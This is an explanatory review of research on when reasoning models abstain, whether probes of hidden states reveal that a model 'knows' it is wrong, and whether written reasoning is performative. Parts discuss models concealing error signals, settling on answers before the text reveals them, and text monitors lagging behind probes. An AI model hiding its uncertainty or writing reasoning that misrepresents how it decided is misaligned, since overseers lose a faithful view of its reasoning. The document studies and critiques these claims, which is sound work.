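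The 14B and 32B reasoning models may not have lost an ability to admit ignorance, because their developers started from base models, which had never had the instruction training in which the other versions may have learned to decline. This caveat doesn't apply to AbstentionBench's two pairs. OpenAI's o1 is also an exception, as Zeng and colleagues point out, because it declined more factual questions than GPT-4o did.

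Sometimes a model's answer conflicts with its trace. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, asked a DeepSeek distilled model who had founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. In the trace, the model settled on Freddie Keppard but wrote that it was "not entirely confident". Its answer named Fred Hager without a hedge. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so the doubt was justified.) Such mismatches made up only 1.0% to 4.6% of wrong outputs in the three models they examined. That figure doesn't measure how often a model gave the same answer as its trace but left out the doubt.

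### When longer thinking turns doubt into confidence

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 12 reasoning models thought about factual questions. They instructed most of the models to answer only if sure. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from low to high effort on SimpleQA, its share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort.

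One of those questions was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, the model considers 2011, 2012 and 2014, writes that it is uncertain, and answers "I don't know". At high effort, it starts with similar doubts and then suggests "maybe in 2005". It then produces a list of that year's fellows that includes Mylopoulos, writes that it is "fairly sure", and answers 2005, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the model produced the list to support a date it had already proposed.

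The trace is a good illustration, but it comes from a handful of case studies and can't show how often this happens. Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined fewer questions when it had more tokens, but that was because with the smallest budget it had been running out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In two of the models, longer thinking led to fewer wrong answers. For Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA, 93% of the eliminated errors became abstentions, not right answers. Extra thinking seems to change a model's willingness to answer more than what it can recall.

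Producing a reasoning trace often reduced errors. Qwen3-8B got 77.1% of SimpleQA questions wrong with thinking turned off and 30.0% wrong with it on. Its accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of that improvement came from declining to answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, turning thinking on raised the error rate from 29.1% to 59.3%. Writing out steps therefore doesn't consistently make models less likely to admit ignorance.

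In the one direct comparison here, prompting models to reason step by step made their decisions about when to abstain slightly worse. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, took five existing methods for deciding when a model should abstain and added this instruction to each. They scored a decision as correct if the model abstained where its answer would have been wrong, or answered where it would have been right. All five methods got worse, by an average of 2.6%. The drop is much smaller than the one in AbstentionBench, and two of the four models had already been trained to reason, so the instruction may have changed less for them.

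### What has changed in 2026

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. Tsvilodub and colleagues show that the problem persists in more recent open models, and there are signs of it in larger models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models decline unsuitable instructions to a robot, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less.

But leading models are no longer all reluctant to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives AI agents pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they shouldn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90% of the first kind and held back on 65% of the second. Claude Opus 4.7 was more cautious, acting correctly on 76% and holding back on 79%. Each model got both tasks in a pair right only about 59% of the time, so Claude's extra caution changed the mix of errors without reducing them overall.

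*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) finds an even wider spread in abstention rates on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a model may not know the answer. But when the researchers replaced the right option with a wrong one, abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average across eight models. Developers can evidently make a model abstain more, but it has proved harder to make it abstain on the right questions.

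### When the answer abstains and the trace does not

Doubt can also appear in the answer but not in the reasoning. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions.

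Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion of each reasoning trace. When models answered "Unknown", 40.6% of the traces had reached the right conclusion. When "Unknown" was replaced with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", models chose that word almost as often. Ling and colleagues conclude that an extra option can lead a model to abstain even when it isn't really uncertain.

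The paper's own figures, though, suggest that "Unknown" may have been the more honest response on many of these problems, and that the trace may have been overconfident. A further 37.4% of those traces had reached the wrong conclusion, so traces that took a side were right only about 52% of the time, close to chance. When the models had to choose between true and false on the problems they had declined, they got about 66% right. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would do as well. The choice of "Cerulean" may also reflect doubt, since one model explained that it was using the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

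An option to abstain can also work as intended. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) had Claude models answer questions about scientific data and let them answer that the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 never chose that option when the data were complete, but chose it 59% of the time when the researchers had removed the data. Model size may partly explain the difference, since Ling and colleagues found the unwanted effect much weaker in the larger instruction-trained versions of Google's Gemma.

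### Whether a doubt was resolved or dropped

A definite answer can be appropriate even when the reasoning before it expresses doubt. In DeepSeek's square-root problem, writing "wait" led the model to recheck its steps. If such a check resolves the doubt, the answer needs no hedge, and counting the case as hidden uncertainty would penalize the model for checking its work.

Questions with missing information are a useful test because they avoid this problem. The model cannot work out the dog's weight by reasoning longer. It can only express the doubt in its answer, leave it out, or assume a weight, which is fair if the answer states the assumption. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 27 of 471 attempted answers to questions with missing context first stated an assumption or noted the gap.

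When the doubt is about a missing fact, it is much harder to tell whether the model resolved it. A model that hesitates over the Mylopoulos date and then recalls a list of fellows might really have remembered the list. We know the list was invented because 2005 is wrong, but the trace would have read the same if the memory had been genuine. A correct answer wouldn't settle the question either, because the model may have guessed. One could test the memory by rerunning the trace from just before the list appears. If the reruns placed Mylopoulos on the lists of several different years, the model probably invented the list to fit the date. If they agreed on 2005, the belief would be stable, but a stable belief can still be false.

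The probabilities of the answer tokens may be of little use here, because the trace has already fixed the answer by then. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the spread of those probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.899 when the model answered directly and 0.492 when it wrote a trace first. The loss was smaller in the other two model families tested.

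A comparison of hedges also misses cases in which the model never expresses doubt because it has changed the question without saying so. Gourabathina and colleagues look for these cases by giving a model only the trace and asking it to reconstruct the question. One of their test questions describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone, but the text doesn't include the answer. The question that gpt-oss-120b reconstructed from its trace was who is *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which a model can answer from a stereotype without detecting that information is missing.

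## Do hidden states show that a model does not know?

When a model expresses doubt about a date and then says it is "fairly sure" of it, the text doesn't show whether the model remembered the date or made it up. Its hidden states might, since probes can predict many errors from them. Some researchers conclude that models know when they are wrong but don't say so. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of this claim. Its probe does predict errors, but later work suggests that much of what the probe detects is the difficulty of the question.

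### A probe that predicts wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without special training to reason, solve 100 competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. They trained a probe to compute an error score from the hidden state at the last token of each trace, using whichever of several layers worked best. On 200 new problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave 0.82, and asking the model for its confidence gave 0.67.

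In one of the wrong traces, the model tries to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly finds 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The trace contains no hedge, and the model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe's error score is 0.93. Across all the problems, the model's average confidence rating was 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

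The probe reached 0.79 from the first step alone, while a classifier using the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the model conceals an error signal.

They repeated the main test on eight other models. The cross-validated scores below come from the original 100 problems, with the probe fitted on four fifths of them and tested on the rest. The last column compares right and wrong traces on the same problem.

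| Model | Answers right | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems | Same-problem gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | not reported | 0.13 |
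| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.30 |

The 72B model has the highest score but got only a third of the problems right, fewer than the 3B model from the same family. This odd result suggests that some of its "errors" were traces that hit the 512-token limit or gave the answer in the wrong format. A probe at the last token could easily distinguish a finished trace from one that stopped mid-sentence.

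Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran into this problem with another model. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to school maths problems counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were right, so many of the original "errors" were due to the shorter limit.

### Hard problems and failing attempts

A probe can also score well without any information about how an attempt is going. Suppose a model tries two problems ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A detector could ignore the traces and give every attempt at the hard problem the same high error score and every attempt at the easy one the same low score. Of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right attempt, it would rank 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and tie on the 18 pairs from the same problem. Ties count as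 half, so its AUROC would be (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that this happens with real data. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 was right, using only the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt. Many published probes score in this range, and they are usually tested with one trace per problem, so problem difficulty alone could produce the whole score.

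The remedy is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, as *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also does. Yuan and colleagues tried this with five traces for each of 50 problems. The last column of the table gives the difference between the probe's average scores for wrong and right traces, in units of their spread. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gaps of 0.55 to 0.69 correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.69, and the 14B model's gap of 0.13 to about 0.54. (The paper's text gives the range as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its own table.)

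For the DeepSeek model, the only one in the study trained to reason, wrong traces got slightly lower error scores than right ones. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems with mixed results, only 14. The difference could well be chance, but the 7B Qwen model had only 13 such problems and still showed a clear gap. The study therefore provides no good evidence that a reasoning model's hidden states distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same problem.

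### How early success becomes predictable

The case for early self-assessment rests partly on David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, and trained probes on its hidden states at different points in the trace. After only four tokens, when the model can have written almost nothing about the problem, the AUROC was 0.84. Measures based on length and next-token probabilities did much worse. David concludes that the model assesses its chances from the outset. (That is different from having chosen an answer, since a model can settle early on a wrong one.)

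The model got 85.1% of the easy problems right and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe could predict correctness fairly well just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Among the easy problems alone, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77, and among the hard ones it was 0.72. The token limit may also have raised the probe's scores. David stopped every trace at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit. Most of these probably never reached an answer, so the probe may partly have been predicting which problems need a long solution.

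Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a similar model and 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Across problems, the probe scored 0.849 after four tokens, close to David's result. Among attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, no better than chance, and it did not improve at any point tested up to 512 tokens. The same-problem comparison used only the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts.

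A probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems on which failures were rare. On two of these problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning.

These results concern early parts of the trace, and more information about an attempt may appear later. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning model's right and wrong runs differed mainly near the end. That comparison also pooled different problems, so difficulty could have affected the result.

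Kirin found better evidence of an early signal in a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Its probe used the first 48 tokens of answers to logic puzzles, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by that point. The probe scored 0.758, while the probabilities of the written tokens scored 0.515.

Kirin then collected answers to 1,164 new puzzles and added simple facts about each puzzle to the comparison, such as the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps needed. These facts and the token probabilities together scored 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised this to 0.734, but the interval around the increase (−0.006 to 0.109) just includes zero, and Kirin calls the result unresolved.

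However, when the probe was given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Difficulty can't explain this, since the puzzle was the same, but timing might. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier in its trace than the right answer did in its trace. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the rest, so it may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon. In the same comparison, the probe was right in 53% of pairs on school maths problems and 57% on another version of the model, neither clearly better than chance.

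### Is the signal hidden?

Concealment would require the signal to be missing from the text. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a classifier that uses only word frequencies, which is poor at detecting signals in mathematics. Their estimate of 0.79 for the first step is also imprecise, since it came from 89 traces and has an interval from 0.63 to 0.84.

Stronger text classifiers narrow the gap with the hidden-state probe. On Kirin's first set of puzzles, a word-frequency classifier scored 0.641, compared with 0.758 for the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770. But its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed which of a model's stated answers counted. On the second set, though, DeBERTa matched the probe even when comparing answers to the same puzzle.

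Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, made a similar comparison on long traces from two Qwen3 reasoning models. They described the text of each trace with eleven features, such as how often the model checked its work or changed course. These features predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.78, and a probe on the hidden states reached 0.81. That improvement of 0.03 or 0.04 is far smaller than a gap of 0.20.

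The low AUROC scores for stated confidence don't establish concealment either. Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe to 100 traces labeled with their results, so it had learned which patterns went with errors, but the model wasn't given that information before it rated its confidence. A model can compute something related to failure without having learned that it predicts failure or how to express it in a rating. The ratings were also somewhat informative. Almost all of them were high, but their AUROC of 0.67 shows that lower ratings tended to go with wrong answers.

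### Why the error signal did not lead to better answers

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers. None worked reliably, and the reasons differ.

One method was to generate several traces and keep the one with the lowest error score. With twelve traces per problem, the 3B model reached 62% accuracy this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The 7B model reached 70%, compared with 72% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A good selector could have done much better, since at least one trace was right on about 90% of the problems. But the traces all belong to the same problem, so a probe that mostly measures difficulty gives them similar scores.

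Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had more success with a predictor trained differently. Its training examples continued the same question and earlier steps with either a true or a false next step, so it could not use the question's difficulty to tell them apart. At each step, the method chose among candidate next steps using the predictor's score and the model's own probabilities. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 57.2% to 58.7% for LLaMA2-13B, and from 75.3% to 77.6% for a DeepSeek distilled model. Choosing randomly among the candidates did worse. For the DeepSeek model, a majority vote reached 76.7%, so the predictor's advantage was small.

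Yuan and colleagues also asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Accuracy fell by three percentage points when they did this for every problem, and rose by just one point when they used the answer key to request reviews only of wrong solutions. Even a perfect detector would therefore have helped little, because the model couldn't use the warning. To correct the cow problem, it had to identify the number 30 as wrong, and a score for the whole trace doesn't show which number is wrong.

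Finding the faulty step from hidden states is harder than predicting that the answer will be wrong. Subhnil and colleagues restarted traces from many points to find the step after which the model almost never recovered. None of their single probes located this step more accurately than a simple rule that guesses a late step from the length of the trace.

The third method was steering, which changes hidden states while the model writes. Yuan and colleagues subtracted the direction in which the probe's score rises. This improved results by four points at best, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's result by six. A probe's weights capture whatever distinguishes right traces from wrong ones. If that is mostly the difficulty of the problem, subtracting the direction removes the sign of difficulty but leaves the problem just as hard. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction,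 and none consistently improved the answers.

The last method was patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. Yuan and colleagues put states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. When they mixed the states from the two runs equally, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them.

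That conclusion goes further than the test. A hidden state also carries information about the sentence in progress and the next word, so mixing states from two different texts can wreck the output whatever the error signal does. Subtracting only the error direction did no such damage, and in the 7B model it raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. (The reported percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make this a gain of two.)

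*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a patching experiment on school maths problems. Researchers took hidden states from traces that ended in wrong answers and copied them into a run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. Some of these states led it to the right answer, so some of the failed traces had contained useful information that the model didn't use.

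None of these attempts trained the model itself to act on the probe's error score, which Yuan and colleagues leave as an open possibility.

### Changing whether the model answers

Hidden states affect whether a model answers more than they affect whether its answer is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an experiment that steered Gemma 3 27B by pushing its hidden states along the direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. At least one internal signal related to confidence therefore affects the model's behavior and is not merely diagnostic.

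In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), steering Gemma 4 31B towards low confidence made it abstain more often. This influence on behaviour doesn't make the confidence accurate. As the title suggests, a model's confidence may have more to do with how committed it is to an answer than with whether the answer is right.

Liu and colleagues used a probe to improve how models handle questions that can't be answered. They trained it on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics questions, using hidden states from throughout the reasoning traces. Its accuracy rose as the traces went on and mostly passed 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing.

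It is less certain what the probe detected. The dataset's unanswerable questions were made by deleting information, adding unrealistic conditions or removing the question itself. Such edits can make a text odd, and the probe may have detected that oddness. The traces also often mention that information is missing, so the later hidden states may reflect doubt that the model had already written down.

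The signal was useful whatever its source. Liu and colleagues ran the probe at the end of each segment of the trace. If it indicated that the question was probably unanswerable, they inserted a warning that information might be missing, with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the reasoning depended on anything the question didn't give. Their method also ended the reasoning early. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 17% to 61% in a DeepSeek distilled model based on Llama 8B, and from 54% to 78% in Qwen3-14B. In all five models they tested, accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2.5 percentage points or rose slightly.

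Much of the increase in abstention came from the written warning. In the distilled Llama model, the warning alone raised abstention to 43%. The early stop alone raised it to only 26%, and the model made up more answers than before. The probe also helped by identifying when to insert the warning. Abstention reached 53% when the warning was instead inserted whenever the model would have said "I don't know" if interrupted. The difference between the two triggers was larger in a distilled Qwen 7B model, where abstention was 42% with this trigger and 74% with the probe.

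Liu and colleagues describe the original failures as erring "knowingly", which is stronger than their interruption data suggest. The models answered "I don't know" at 70% to 87% of the interruption points, depending on the model, in traces that ended in abstention, but at only 6% to 37% in traces that ended in a made-up answer. In the failures, then, the tendency to abstain came and went, and the models usually gave an answer instead. The remedy may have worked here, when attempts to improve mathematical reasoning did not, because a correct answer was impossible and the remedy only had to change the decision to answer.

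### False memories that look like real ones

With factual questions, a probe may detect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by distinguishing two kinds of error. A model that has learned almost nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", a guess with little connection to her. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong association between the two. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where Obama worked.

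To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the person or thing named in the prompt at the point where it produces the answer. If the probabilities of possible answers changed more than they did on average for correct facts, the answer depended on what the model associated with that subject. They collected more than 12,000 short completions from each of two models, then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct facts.

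In LLaMA-3-8B, the probes detected errors with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 when the error did not involve a strong association, and 0.58 to 0.69 when it was based on an association. For these association-based errors, the probabilities of the answer tokens did no better than chance.

Training the model to refuse questions produced the same divide. After learning to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore treated false associations much like real knowledge. Training it to refuse questions that had produced associated errors raised its refusals of similar questions to only 33%.

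Errors based on associations are also more common for popular subjects, where users might expect a model to be reliable. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1% of answers about the least popular.

This work covers short completions from models without reasoning traces. A trace could help by recalling a fact that contradicts the false one, or make the problem worse by adding associations that fit it. In the Serra example, 1961 may have come from what the model associated with the sculptor's early career. If so, a probe trained on short factual answers might classify the date as recalled.

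A model can also repeatedly fail to produce a fact that it has, so failure to answer does not prove that the knowledge is missing. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that for 7.2% of questions on average, a model never gave a particular correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though its internal scores ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

### What "representing not knowing" can mean

There is strong evidence that an outsider with graded examples can use a model's hidden states to predict which questions it will get wrong. This is the weakest sense in which hidden states show that a model does not know. Much of the prediction comes from features of the question, but this isn't always a flaw. Whether a model has any information about Brenda Johnston, for example, depends on the question and the model, and is the same in every attempt. Comparing attempts at the same question is therefore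 the right way to test whether a model detects that its reasoning is going wrong, but not whether it has the fact at all.

A probe might still be detecting that a question is hard rather than that its model does not know the answer. Some difficulty is visible in the question itself, such as the length of a puzzle. One way to separate the two would be to use questions that look equally hard but that one model gets right and another gets wrong. If a probe tracks what its own model knows, its scores should predict that model's failures and not the other's.

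There is little evidence of a single "I don't know" signal that works across subjects. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probe scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on science questions, close to guessing. Probes can also miss errors on problems that are beyond a model's ability. In the Subhnil study's 8B model, the probe rated the answer more likely right than wrong in about four fifths of the failed traces on such problems.

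In a stronger sense, hidden states show that a model does not know only if the model itself uses the information in them. The Gemma experiments support the claim that it does so when deciding whether to answer or abstain. They don't show that a reasoning model registers a particular mistake halfway through a long proof, and the comparisons within a single problem give only slight support for that.

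Saying that a model conceals its ignorance is an even stronger claim. It requires that the hidden information be about the model's own lack of knowledge, that it be missing from the text, and that the model be able to report it. No study here establishes all three. The cow trace had an error score of 0.93 and a confidence of 5 out of 5. This could be concealment, but the model may also never have connected the signal to the possibility of being wrong.

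## Settling on an answer first and writing the reasoning afterwards

The probes in the previous section predicted whether an answer would be right. Researchers can also train a probe to predict which answer a model will give. If the prediction succeeds near the start of a reasoning trace, this suggests that the model settled on its answer early, though that answer may come from knowledge or be a guess.

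### Reading the answer before the text gives it away

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model's hidden states and its written reasoning predict its final answer. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and at many points in each trace tried to predict which of the four options the model would eventually choose. The easier test, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly calls for recall. The harder one, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions.

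Their main tool was an attention probe, which reads the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. Averaged over all points in the trace, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice on the easier test 88% of the time. An ordinary probe, which reads the hidden state at a single token, was right only 32% of the time, little better than guessing.

Such a probe might compute answers that the model hasn't reached. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training a probe on random labels, and it scored near chance. But it would have scored near chance whether or not probes can compute answers themselves, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

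Forced answering, which is similar to Yu and colleagues' truncation test, is a better safeguard because the model itself supplies the answer. Here the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, monitored the text alone. It read the trace so far and named the option that the reasoning favoured, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one yet. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The probe always had to name an option, so part of any gap between the probe and the monitor comes from these instructions.

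### Early answers on easy questions

Boppana and colleagues summarize the comparison with a performativity rate, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises over the trace and how fast the monitor's does. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.20 to 0.95, the gains are 0.15 and 0.75, so the rate is 0.60. If both gained 0.45, the rate would be zero, even if the probe was more accurate throughout.

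| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figure of 0.417 means that, on the easier test, DeepSeek-R1's answer was largely readable from the start but became clear in the text only much later. It doesn't mean that 41.7% of the trace was for show. On the harder test, the two measures rose almost together, as they should if the model was still working out the answer. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS.

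The researchers trained the probes only on the easier test, which could have made the probes worse at detecting early answers on the harder one. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave the same pattern.

One of the easier questions is about what "New World Order" meant. The probe had more than 90% confidence in one option before the trace began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

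Larger models settled on an answer earlier. In the smallest distilled DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on the easier test and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits the 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which reported that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, and that models were less faithful on easier addition problems. This is probably because larger models can answer more questions without working through them.

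### Second thoughts in confident traces

If a model has already settled on its answer, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" could be habits that reflect no real doubt. To test this, Boppana and colleagues selected the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on the easier test. The monitor marked the steps in these traces that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realization.

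Second thoughts occurred 2.0 times per hundred steps in the steadily confident traces and 4.5 times in the others. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 5.3 and 9.6 per hundred steps.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that second thoughts reflect real uncertainty. They write in their abstract that second thoughts occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. That wording is too strong, because second thoughts were still about half as common in the steadily confident traces. Harder questions may also produce both lower confidence and more second thoughts, without the lower confidence causing the second thoughts.

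A link in timing would be better evidence. The researchers checked whether second thoughts appeared within ten steps after the probe's leading probability jumped by 20 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, second thoughts were about twice as common after a jump on the easier test, but not on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, they seemed to come before the jumps in some comparisons. The results also varied considerably with the size of the jump and the number of steps, so a "wait" in the text doesn't reliably mark when the model's preference changes.

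### Knowledge or a guess

These methods all predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not it is true. A probe's confidence may therefore be just as high when the model is about to repeat a false belief as when it is about to recall a fact.

One result suggests that the model knew most of its early answers on the easier test, rather than guessing them. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's option as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. But they don't count the early answers that were wrong, and even with accuracy this high, some early answers could have been confident guesses.

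In one of their examples, the model was asked what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the versions (in Python 3, the command is an error because it lacks brackets), and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. If the researchers had stopped the trace at 90%, they would have recorded the wrong answer.

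Other papers do examine wrong commitments separately. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) confirms that a model can settle on a wrong answer before stating it. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) counts how often this happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that answers questions about images. The researchers took the questions the model got wrong after reasoning and scored each answer option at five points in the trace. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had the highest score by the midpoint and remained highest afterwards.

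That figure covers only errors. If the right option also leads by the midpoint in a third of correct answers, early commitment doesn't indicate whether an answer is a guess, but if the rate is 80%, it is evidence that the answer is right.

The wrong answer sometimes took the lead only after the reasoning began. In the paper's illustration, the right option is slightly ahead before the trace starts, at 0.285 to 0.268, but the wrong one overtakes it within the first quarter of the trace. The early reasoning seems to have caused this mistake, and only the later reasoning did not affect the choice.

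*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) finds a far higher error rate, but on one question, about whether to walk or drive somewhere, where the correct answer is to drive. An open model chose walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. When allowed to think first, it still chose walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled runs. Early commitment would explain this result, but so would the model making the same mistake in its reasoning each time.

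### Step-by-step evidence, and what it misses

Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) report early commitment across a wider range of tasks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They ran nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning tests. After each step, they used a technique called the logit lens to convert the hidden states directly into token probabilities. They counted the model as committed if the right answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the right answer had yet appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", in which the probability hardly moved.

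This measure tracks the correct answer rather than the answer the model gives. Suppose a model settles on a wrong year at the first step and argues for it to the end. The correct year never gains probability and never appears in the text, so the two readings agree at every step and the trace gets a perfect score. The study therefore can't detect this kind of early commitment, which is the kind that matters most here.

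Confabulated steps do not always follow an early commitment. About 85% of them came from traces in which the model had not committed to an answer two or more steps before stating it. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the right answer tended to appear in the text before the hidden states favoured it. In some of those cases, the model may only have listed the right option among the others.

Li and colleagues also tested whether confabulated steps contribute anything. They cut a trace at the confabulated step where the right answer was most probable and asked the model for an answer. It was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the trace at a random step, but that way of choosing the confabulated step favored it. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and there was no advantage on the mathematics test MATH-500 or on GPQA-Diamond. Replacing the text of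 a confabulated step with text from another trace lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps, so some confabulated steps seem dispensable.

In the five models tested both with and without a reasoning trace, accuracy was 68.6% with the trace and 27.0% without it, so on many questions the models needed to write out their reasoning before they could answer correctly.

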